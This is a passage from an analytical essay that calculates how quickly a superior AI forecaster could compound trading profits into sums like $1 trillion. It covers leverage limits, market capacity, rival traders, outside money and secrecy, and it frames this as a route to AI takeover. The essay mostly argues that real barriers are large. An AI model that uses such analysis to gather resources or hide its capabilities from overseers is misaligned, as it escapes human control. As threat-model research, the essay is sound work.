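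The times also assume that nobody forces the trader to stop. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) models an investor who must stop if their wealth ever falls to a fixed lower limit. If a trader's backers set that limit at half the starting money, a full-Kelly trader has a 1 in 2 chance of ever reaching $1 trillion, whatever their Sharpe ratio, and a half-Kelly trader has a 7 in 8 chance.

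### The effect of a leverage limit

Few strategies are volatile enough to produce swings of 300% a year without borrowing. Suppose a strategy earns 30% a year with a standard deviation of 10%, so that its Sharpe ratio is 3. The Kelly leverage is 0.30/0.01 = 30, and a trader with $1 million would have to hold $30 million of positions. At any lower leverage f, the growth rate is

g = 0.30f − 0.005f²

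The table shows the average time to grow $1 million into $1 trillion at different levels of leverage. The last column gives the sudden loss on the underlying strategy that would wipe out the trader.

| Leverage | Growth rate per year | Years to $1 trillion | Sudden loss that wipes out the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 47 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 24 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.38 | 10 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 5.5 | 10% |
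| 15 (half Kelly) | 3.38 | 4.1 | 6.7% |
| 30 (full Kelly) | 4.50 | 3.1 | 3.3% |

If brokers allow at most fivefold leverage, the time needed rises from 3.1 years to 10. When Thorp wrote, American rules limited ordinary customers to an initial leverage of 2, which would raise the time to 24 years.

At leverage of 30, the loss that wipes out the trader is about five times the strategy's daily standard deviation of 0.63%. A loss that large would almost never happen under a normal distribution, but it is more likely in real markets because their returns have fat tails.

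A leverage limit also changes which strategies are best, because growth no longer depends only on the Sharpe ratio. Under a tight limit, growth is close to the limit multiplied by the expected return, so a very safe strategy with a small return grows slowly. The next table compares three strategies under a fivefold limit.

| Expected return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Kelly leverage | Years at Kelly leverage | Years with a fivefold limit |
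|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 3.3 | 28 | 28 |
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 30 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.28 | 28 |

The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 10 is now no faster than the one with a ratio of 1. This matters for forecasts about AI because one obvious use of a superior forecaster is to combine thousands of tiny, nearly independent edges. That produces a high Sharpe ratio but a low return per dollar of positions, and a leverage limit slows such strategies the most.

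Real portfolios show the same effect. At the growth rates Art Quaife calculated for the company portfolio, a millionfold gain would take 6.6 years with unlimited borrowing, 22 years with leverage of 2, and 38 years without borrowing, where growth is only 0.36 a year. Thorp's partnership had a Sharpe ratio of about 2.3, so it would have needed about five years for the same gain at full Kelly. At the 20% a year it actually earned, it would have needed 76 years.

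### The claim of 2% a day

A participant in an online discussion of AI takeover suggested that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most of the mental work people do) might earn 2% a day by anticipating the moves of other traders. Compounded over 252 trading days, this multiplies the starting sum by

1.02^252 = 147

The growth rate is 252 × ln 1.02 = 4.99 a year, and $1 million becomes $1 trillion in 2.8 years.

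At full Kelly, S²/2 has to equal 4.99, so the yearly Sharpe ratio S is about 3.2, the lowest that allows this growth. Wealth then has a standard deviation of about 20% a day. To get the same growth with a standard deviation of only 50% a year, or about 3% a day, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of (4.99 + 0.125)/0.5, or about 10.

The claim is weaker if 2% is the average daily return rather than the growth rate. At full Kelly, variance then reduces the growth rate to half the average return. Mean wealth still grows 147-fold in a year, but median wealth grows only 12-fold, and the average time to $1 trillion rises to 5.5 years. The required Sharpe ratio falls to 2.2, slightly below that of Thorp's partnership.

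A full-Kelly bettor who makes one bet a day on the 60% coin grows their bankroll by 2% a day. A trader could match this in the stock market by correctly predicting the direction of an index that moves 1% a day, 60% of the time. The Kelly stake is a fifth of the bankroll, so the trader has to gain or lose 20% of their wealth on a 1% move, which requires 20 times leverage.

A trader who can't predict the index that well could make many bets with a smaller edge. Suppose 100 shares each move up or down by 1% a day, independently, and the trader predicts each direction correctly 51% of the time. Each position then has an expected return of 0.02% a day and a standard deviation of 1%. The Kelly position in each share is twice the trader's capital, or 200 times capital in total. The expected return on capital is 4% a day, but variance reduces growth to half of that, again 2% a day.

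At 51% accuracy, the plan depends on high leverage. If leverage is limited to ten times capital, the average return drops to 0.2% a day, and reaching $1 trillion takes 28 years instead of 2.8. Trading costs also slow growth. If the trader pays 0.01% of the value of the positions each day, the expected profit is halved and the highest possible growth rate falls by three quarters, even with unlimited leverage.

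Some bettors have come close to 2% a day for short periods. The bankroll in Thorp's sports betting test grew at 1.2% per betting day for 101 days, starting from $50,000. The five professional traders in Elm Wealth's game had a median gain of 60% over 15 days, or about 3% a day, but they could read the next day's front page and paid no trading costs. A forecaster with excellent information might earn 2% a day on a small bankroll for a while. The claim requires that rate to continue for almost three years while the bankroll grows a millionfold, and no record comes near that. The claim would be easy to test early, since a trader with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 3.2 needs only about five months to show a result two standard errors above zero.

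### How widely arrival times vary

Two traders with the same edge can reach $1 trillion years apart. Let L be the distance ln(target/start), and let v be the yearly standard deviation of wealth. By the average arrival time, L/g, luck has moved the logarithm of wealth up or down by about v√(L/g). A trader who is that far behind needs this amount divided by g in extra years, so the standard deviation of the arrival time is

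v√(L/g) / g

At full Kelly, the standard deviation of the time equals the average time multiplied by √(2/L), so the relative spread doesn't depend on the forecaster's skill. It is 38% of the average when starting from $1 million and 66% when starting from $10 billion, because good and bad luck have less time to cancel out when the starting sum is closer to the target.

Thorp also gives a formula for the chance of reaching the target at some point within T years. In the notation used here it is

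Φ((gT − L)/(v√T)) + exp(2gL/v²) × Φ(−(gT + L)/(v√T))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The first term is the chance of being above the target at time T. The second adds the histories in which wealth reached the target earlier and then fell back below it.

The table gives the formula's times, in years, for a Sharpe ratio of 2. They are four times as long for a ratio of 1 and a quarter as long for a ratio of 4.

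| Start and stake | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Average | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, full Kelly | 4.0 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| $1 million, half Kelly | 6.8 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| $10 billion, full Kelly | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| $10 billion, half Kelly | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The average is later than the median because a few unlucky traders take very long. These unlucky cases also make half Kelly look better. From $1 million, it is 2.3 years slower on average, but the date by which success is 90% likely moves back by only a year and a half. Someone who worries that an AI might become rich early should look at the first column instead, where full Kelly has a 10% chance of success within four years. (A trader who bets to meet one fixed deadline can raise the chance for that date further, at the risk of ending with nothing.)

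Thorp writes that even a very small stake can't halve the spread of results around a given amount of expected growth. This appears to be a mistake, because his formula scales the standard deviation with time instead of the square root of time. With that corrected, half Kelly narrows the spread by 42% and quarter Kelly by 62%, so a trader willing to wait longer can make the date they reach the sum as predictable as they like.

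A bettor is also more likely to reach a target at some point than to have at least that much at the end. In one of Thorp's examples, a player bets 2% of the bankroll on a coin that wins 51% of the time. The player has a 92% chance of doubling the bankroll at some point within 10,000 bets, but only a 74% chance of having at least double at the end.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from one case and changes one input at a time. In the starting case, a full-Kelly trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 turns $1 million into $1 trillion.

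| Change | Average time in years |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| Target of $336 billion (China's military spending in 2025) | 6.4 |
| Target of $9.5 trillion (ten years of American military spending) | 8.0 |
| Start with $10 million | 5.8 |
| Cash earns 4% interest | 6.8 |
| Half Kelly | 9.2 |
| Fivefold leverage limit on a strategy with a standard deviation of 10% | 16 |
| Sharpe ratio of 2.2 | 5.7 |
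| Sharpe ratio of 1 | 28 |

The target hardly affects the time, even though it looks like the most arbitrary part of the calculation. The largest target in the table is 28 times the smallest but takes only a quarter longer to reach. Starting capital matters little for the same reason. Raising the Sharpe ratio by 10% saves slightly more time than starting with ten times as much money, and doubling it from 2 to 4 saves as much time as starting with $32 billion.

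The Sharpe ratio is therefore the most important input for a trader who can borrow freely. Under a tight leverage limit, the expected return per dollar of positions and the limit itself matter more. Both can change the time needed to reach a decisive sum from a few years to a few decades.

The Sharpe ratio is also the input that traders know least about. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) finds that uncertainty about an asset's average return makes the best leverage depend on the time horizon. Random daily gains and losses partly cancel over the years, so their effect on the logarithm of wealth grows only with the square root of time, but a mistake about the average return pushes wealth in the same direction every year, so its effect grows in proportion to time.

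Suppose a trader estimates a ratio of 2, knows the strategy's volatility exactly and never revises the estimate. The table shows the average time from $1 million to $1 trillion if the true ratio is different.

| True Sharpe ratio | Full Kelly on the estimate | Half Kelly on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No finite average | 28 years |
| 1.5 | 14 years | 14 years |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 9.2 years |
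| 2.5 | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |

Betting full Kelly on the estimate is faster only if the true ratio is above 1.5. If the true ratio is 1, the stake is twice the right size and produces no growth.

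## How market size, outside money and rivals change the estimate

The times in the previous section assume that a trader with $10 billion can earn the same percentage return as a trader with $1 million, but real opportunities are finite. Suppose a forecaster works out that a drug trial has succeeded, and that a share now selling at $10 will be worth $20 once the result comes out. Other people are willing to sell 10 million shares, at prices spread evenly between $10 and $20. A trader with $1 million can buy almost 100,000 shares at little more than $10 each and nearly double the money. A trader who buys all 10 million shares spends $150 million, an average of $15 each, and makes $50 million. A trader with $10 billion can make no more than that, which is a return of 0.5%.

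The largest yearly profit that a strategy can earn before its own trades remove the edge is its capacity, P.

### Growth up to a limit

A simple model splits the climb into two phases. Wealth W first grows at the rate g, which gives a yearly profit of gW. When that profit reaches P, at a wealth of P/g, it stops rising, and wealth then grows by P a year:

years = ln((P/g) / start) / g + (target − P/g) / P

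At full Kelly and a Sharpe ratio of 3, g is 4.5. With a start of $1 million and an illustrative capacity, P, of $20 billion in profit a year, the first phase takes 1.9 years and ends at $4.4 billion. Reaching $1 trillion takes another 50 years. If the edge stayed constant, growing from $1 million to $1 trillion would take only 3.1 years. A gradual slowdown gives almost the same answer as the two-phase calculation. If yearly profit is 1/(1/(gW) + 1/P), the total is about 53 years, which is the 3 years needed with a constant edge plus the 50 years needed to earn $1 trillion at capacity.

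The revenues of leading trading firms suggest realistic values for P. Jane Street, which trades thousands of securities at high speed, had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025 (Bloomberg, *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*). It made more than $40 billion in the first seven months of 2026, even after losing about $15 billion in July. Citadel Securities made $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (东方财富网, *城堡证券前九个月净交易收入达创纪录的150亿美元*, 2026). Virtu, a smaller firm, made $704 million in the third quarter (Benzinga, *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The table keeps g at 4.5 and starting capital at $1 million.

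| Yearly capacity | Basis | Years of compounding | Years at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.8 billion | Virtu, third quarter of 2026, times four | 1.4 | 355 |
| $20 billion | Citadel Securities, 2026 pace | 1.9 | 50 |
| $39.6 billion | Jane Street, 2025 | 2.0 | 25 |
| $69 billion | Jane Street, 2026 pace | 2.1 | 14 |
| $200 billion | Hypothetical | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| $1 trillion | Hypothetical | 2.7 | 0.8 |

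The Jane Street rows make the climb look shorter than it would be, because they use revenue rather than profit. According to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*, the firm made a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that margin, its 2025 revenue would leave about $25 billion of profit, and the climb would take 41 years. The revenue also includes gains on long-term stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, and those gains have little to do with repeated short-term forecasts.

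However, these firms compete with one another, and a better forecaster could take business from all of them. Even a trader who earned the 2026 revenues of all three, about $91 billion a year, would need 13 years.

Firms that manage more money also tend to earn lower percentage returns. Virtu's annual trading income, before costs, is about 83% of its $3.4 billion in trading capital. The hedge fund company Millennium, which manages $92 billion, was up 8.2% for the year by the end of July, as Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff* reports. The two run different businesses, so size explains only part of the gap.

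Capacity changes which inputs matter. With P at $39.6 billion, doubling the Sharpe ratio from 3 to 6 cuts less than a year and a half from the 27 years. The target hardly affected the time at a constant edge, but now it matters a great deal. Reaching a sum equal to China's yearly military spending takes 10 years, while reaching ten years' worth of American military spending takes about 240. If the trader earns 4% a year elsewhere on wealth the strategy can't absorb, the second phase shrinks from 25 years to 17.

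A better forecaster can still gain by raising P. Suppose a strategy earns 30% a year on small positions, and each $10 billion of positions lowers the return by one percentage point. The most profitable size is $150 billion, where the return is 15% and the yearly profit is $22.5 billion. If the strategy earned 60% on small positions, the best size would be $300 billion and the yearly profit $90 billion. Doubling the edge here quadruples the maximum profit. The table's figures come from firms with today's forecasting ability, so they don't limit what a much better forecaster could earn.

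Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, built a simulated market for ten American shares in which trades move prices. For their benchmark, a trader who understands perfectly how prices form, the best share of wealth to hold in a stock falls as the trader grows richer. AI traders that learned by trial and error also reduced this share as they grew richer, but not by enough when several traded at once. Gufler and colleagues warn that tests on fixed historical prices can overstate what such systems would earn, because those prices can't react to the trades.

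### When everyone is a Kelly bettor

The two-phase model takes P as given. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out instead how prices respond if every bettor follows the Kelly rule. In their market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens. Let w be a bettor's share of all the money in the market, p the bettor's probability for the event and m the price. After a Kelly bet, the share becomes

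w × p/m if the event happens, and w × (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

Bets only move money from one bettor to another, so the new shares must still add up to 1. If the event happens, the sum of all the w × p/m is therefore 1, which means that

m = the sum of w × p over all bettors

The price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. The rule for the new shares is also Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. If w is the probability before the event that a bettor's forecasts are the right ones, w × p/m is the probability afterwards. Accurate bettors therefore gain shares of the wealth at the same rate as a statistician would gain confidence in their forecasts.

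Suppose a predictor owns a millionth of the pool and correctly says 53% when everyone else says 50%. The ratio of the predictor's wealth to everyone else's is multiplied by 0.53/0.50 each time the event happens and by 0.47/0.50 each time it doesn't. The logarithm of this ratio rises by an average of 0.0018 per bet, the same as the growth rate of the 53% coin. To own half the pool, the predictor needs a gain of ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, which takes about 7,700 bets. Luck moves this by roughly 2,900 bets in either direction.

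| Predictor's share of the pool | Price | Growth rate per bet | Bets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 50.0% | 0.0018 | 0 |
| 1% | 50.0% | 0.0018 | 5,100 |
| 10% | 50.3% | 0.0015 | 6,500 |
| 50% | 51.5% | 0.00045 | 7,700 |
| 90% | 52.7% | 0.00002 | 8,900 |

The predictor's growth fades as the price approaches 53%, but only after the predictor owns much of the pool. At fixed odds, the same 500,000-fold gain would take about 7,300 bets, so price changes add only about 400. This result is much more favourable than the two-phase model's, and it depends on how the other bettors behave. In every round they stake the full Kelly fraction of all their money on a wrong belief, and they never learn. Beygelzimer and colleagues also assume that bettors ignore their own effect on the price, which makes little sense for someone who owns half the market.

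The predictor moves the price sooner if the other bettors stake less than full Kelly. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fifth of Kelly is the same as betting full Kelly after moving one's belief four fifths of the way towards the market price. If everyone else stakes a fifth of Kelly, the price reaches 51.5% when the predictor owns a sixth of the pool instead of half.

A rival can slow the predictor far more. Suppose a rival starts with a thousandth of the pool and estimates the probability at 52%, which makes it slightly less accurate than the predictor but a thousand times richer. After about 4,300 bets, the rival owns half the pool and the price is about 51%. About 1,400 bets later, the rival owns nine tenths, the price is close to 52%, and the predictor has lost most of its advantage over the price. The predictor gains only 0.0002 per bet on the rival, so it needs about 34,500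 bets to own half the pool.

The predictor does worst against a crowd with many different opinions. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors, each with a fixed estimate of the event's probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. Money moved to the bettors who were nearly right, so the price closely followed the frequency with which the event had happened so far. Against a large crowd like this, a predictor who knows from the start that the true probability is 53% typically multiplies a small sum by about 42 in 7,700 bets. At fixed even odds the factor would be a million, but here the price reflects most of the predictor's knowledge within a few hundred bets. A long run of compounding therefore requires either mistakes that nearly everyone shares and that betting results don't correct, or a steady supply of new mistakes.

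The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that markets in which people can trade on every possible event favour investors with accurate beliefs, all else being equal. But an accurate investor who spends wealth too quickly can still lose out to less accurate ones. If the predictor in the 53% example spent 0.2% of their wealth on computing after every bet, and the others spent nothing, the predictor's share of the pool would shrink.

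### Model markets with AI traders

The forecaster Nuño Sempere simulated a betting market between humans and a slightly more precise AI in *On the Recalcitrance of Granularity and Knowledge Integration*. He was replying to Sebastian Benthall, who had argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because the components of prediction run into limits. In each round, the program draws the true probability of an event at random. All humans together have about $100 trillion and round the probability to the nearest 1%, while the AI rounds it to the nearest 0.1%. The two sides bet at odds halfway between their estimates. The AI starts with $1,000, stakes the Kelly fraction and wins all the humans' money within two million bets.

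The AI's growth rate is about 0.00001 per bet, or one doubling about every 60,000 bets, so the result depends on how many bets it can make. Sempere argues that it could make enough, because Virtu has processed as many as five million trades in a day. At that pace the AI would own the world in less than half a day. Virtu's own history is good evidence against this, because its income has grown well but far more slowly. The article that Sempere quotes reported trading income of $732 million for a year, and Virtu now makes almost that much in a quarter.

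The difference arises because the program keeps the odds fixed and doesn't subtract the AI's winnings from the humans' money. Near the end, the humans accept bets of hundreds of billions of dollars from an opponent who has been beating them for two million rounds. The model does show that two well-calibrated forecasters can differ in skill and that the better one can profit from the difference. That is enough to answer Benthall's argument, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how long a takeover would take.

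Song and Jain's *Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?* (2022) models an economy of traditional investors and AI investors, and assumes that the AI investors predict the future more accurately. Even so, the AI investors don't always beat the market in the long run, and under some market parameters they may even die out. This refutes the claim that better prediction must win in the end, but it doesn't show how likely a real market is to have such parameters.

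*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the AI traders have no private information. It models repeated trading in a single asset. Human traders receive private signals about the asset's value, some traders buy and sell at random, and the AI traders learn only from prices and their own profits. Dou and colleagues prove that the AI traders all converge on the same strategy, the best one available without private information. Fully rational humans always earn more than the AI traders because they combine their own signals with the information in prices.

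Even humans who ignore the information in prices can beat the AI. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of the traders are human, and half of those humans do so. When the standard deviation of random trading is more than 0.3 times that of the asset's value, prices are too noisy for the AI to learn from, and the humans who ignore them always win. When it is less than 0.15 times, the AI wins only if the humans' signals are middling. Very good signals give the humans an advantage the AI can't match, and very poor ones leave too little information in prices for the AI to use.

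Dou and colleagues deliberately remove any information advantage the AI might have, to study learning from prices alone. Their result therefore doesn't show that humans will always beat AI in markets. A system that reads every company filing and satellite image would have signals of its own. The traders' fortunes also don't compound in this model, so we can't use it to estimate how long reaching any target would take.

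Their more relevant result here is that each AI trader's profit falls towards zero as more of them use the same learned strategy. A company with the only superior predictor would avoid this for a while, but if several companies develop similar systems within months of one another, they would have to share the same capacity. In simulations by Gufler and colleagues, competition also makes learning harder, because each AI's experimental trades add noise to the prices from which the others learn.

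### Outside money

A trader with a good record doesn't have to start from $1 million, because investors and banks will supply more. This shortens the first phase but leaves P unchanged. With a capacity of $39.6 billion, someone who starts with $10 billion skips the first phase and needs 25 years to reach $1 trillion instead of 27. But if investors supply the capital and the trader keeps a fifth of the profit, the trader's own fortune grows by about $8 billion a year and takes about 126 years to reach $1 trillion.

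Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies, is a recent example of how quickly a fund can grow and then lose money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had never managed money, launched it in early 2025 with less than $1 billion. By the beginning of July 2026 it had grown to around $45 billion, according to Financial Express' *'Very expensive scars'*. AI shares fell steeply that month, and the fund lost 67%. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it sold most of its shares to the hedge fund Citadel at a 10% discount.

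finanzen.at's *KI-Hype kippt* (2026) reports that the fund was still up 80% for the year. It must therefore have multiplied its investors' money by about 5.5 between January and the end of June. That is faster than a full-Kelly trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would typically grow their money in half a year. But the growth came largely from one theme, with borrowed money, during a boom in AI shares, so it is weak evidence that the fund can make many separate forecasts better than the market.

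The fund's size and publicity made its losses worse. Other investors had copied its positions, and Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that shares publicly associated with the fund came under growing pressure as its troubles deepened, which he compared to a bank run. The Kelly formulas ignore the risk that prices can move against a large trader because other people know the trader may have to sell.

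A trader with outside money also has reason to bet smaller, because clients may withdraw after the large losses that full Kelly brings. Smaller stakes lengthen the first phase again, but this has little effect on the total because the first phase is a small part of it.

An AI company can also raise money by selling shares in itself instead of trading. In 2024, xAI raised $6 billion in one funding round, according to gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). A trader with $1 million and a growth rate of 4.5 would need almost two years to earn that much. Situational Awareness alone held a stake in Anthropic worth between $3.5 billion and $5 billion. Investors pay now for profits they expect later, and the company doesn't risk losing the money in a market crash. For a company that investors already trust, selling shares is probably the faster and safer way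 to raise sums up to tens of billions of dollars. But the company must persuade investors to buy, which is hard to do in secret.

### The case for trading, and the search for new markets

In a March 2026 post quoted by the AI-generated news site gentic.news, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argues that financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". He concludes that the first lab to develop one would keep it secret for as long as possible, because trading would earn more than selling access.

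A trader needs no customers or sales staff, and markets pay within days. In the first phase of the model, a Sharpe ratio of 3 turns $1 million into about $8 billion in two years. If other investors own about $100 trillion, as in Sempere's toy market, a profit of $40 billion a year costs them 0.04% of their wealth, and most would never notice.

But the phrase "almost by definition" is too strong, because even a superhuman forecaster has to beat prices that combine the work of many people and machines. Secrecy is also difficult at scale. Rivals who see that they lose money on certain trades can stop making them or try to copy the winner, even if they don't know that an AI exists. The losing firms are often best able to notice, because they compete for the same opportunities every day.

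The strongest reply on Mollick's side is that a superior predictor could keep finding new mistakes as rivals correct the old ones. A company could search for them by running more copies of its AI, which is easier than hiring and training thousands of analysts. If each discovery were worth $50 million, as in the drug trial example, a trader who wanted $100 billion a year would need 2,000 of them, or about eight per trading day. No public record shows anything close to this, but betting theory doesn't rule it out.

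If new markets keep raising the capacity, compounding resumes at a slower rate. Suppose P is $39.6 billion when the second phase begins and then grows steadily.

| Growth of capacity | Total years from $1 million to $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 10% a year | 15 |
| Doubles every two years | 8.6 |
| Doubles every year | 6.2 |

In the long run, the fortune can't double faster than capacity does, however good the forecasts are. Fast growth from a high level is still possible for a while. Jane Street's revenue in 2026 was running about 70% above its 2025 level, though part of the increase came from its gains on AI companies.

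Sustaining such growth would be harder, because a sensible trader exploits the best opportunities first. Suppose the largest market offers $20 billion a year, the second-largest offers half as much, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. A hundred markets would then provide $104 billion a year, and a thousand would provide $150 billion. If the trader could trade in all of them from the start, reaching $1 trillion would take about 12 years with a hundred markets and 9 years with a thousand.
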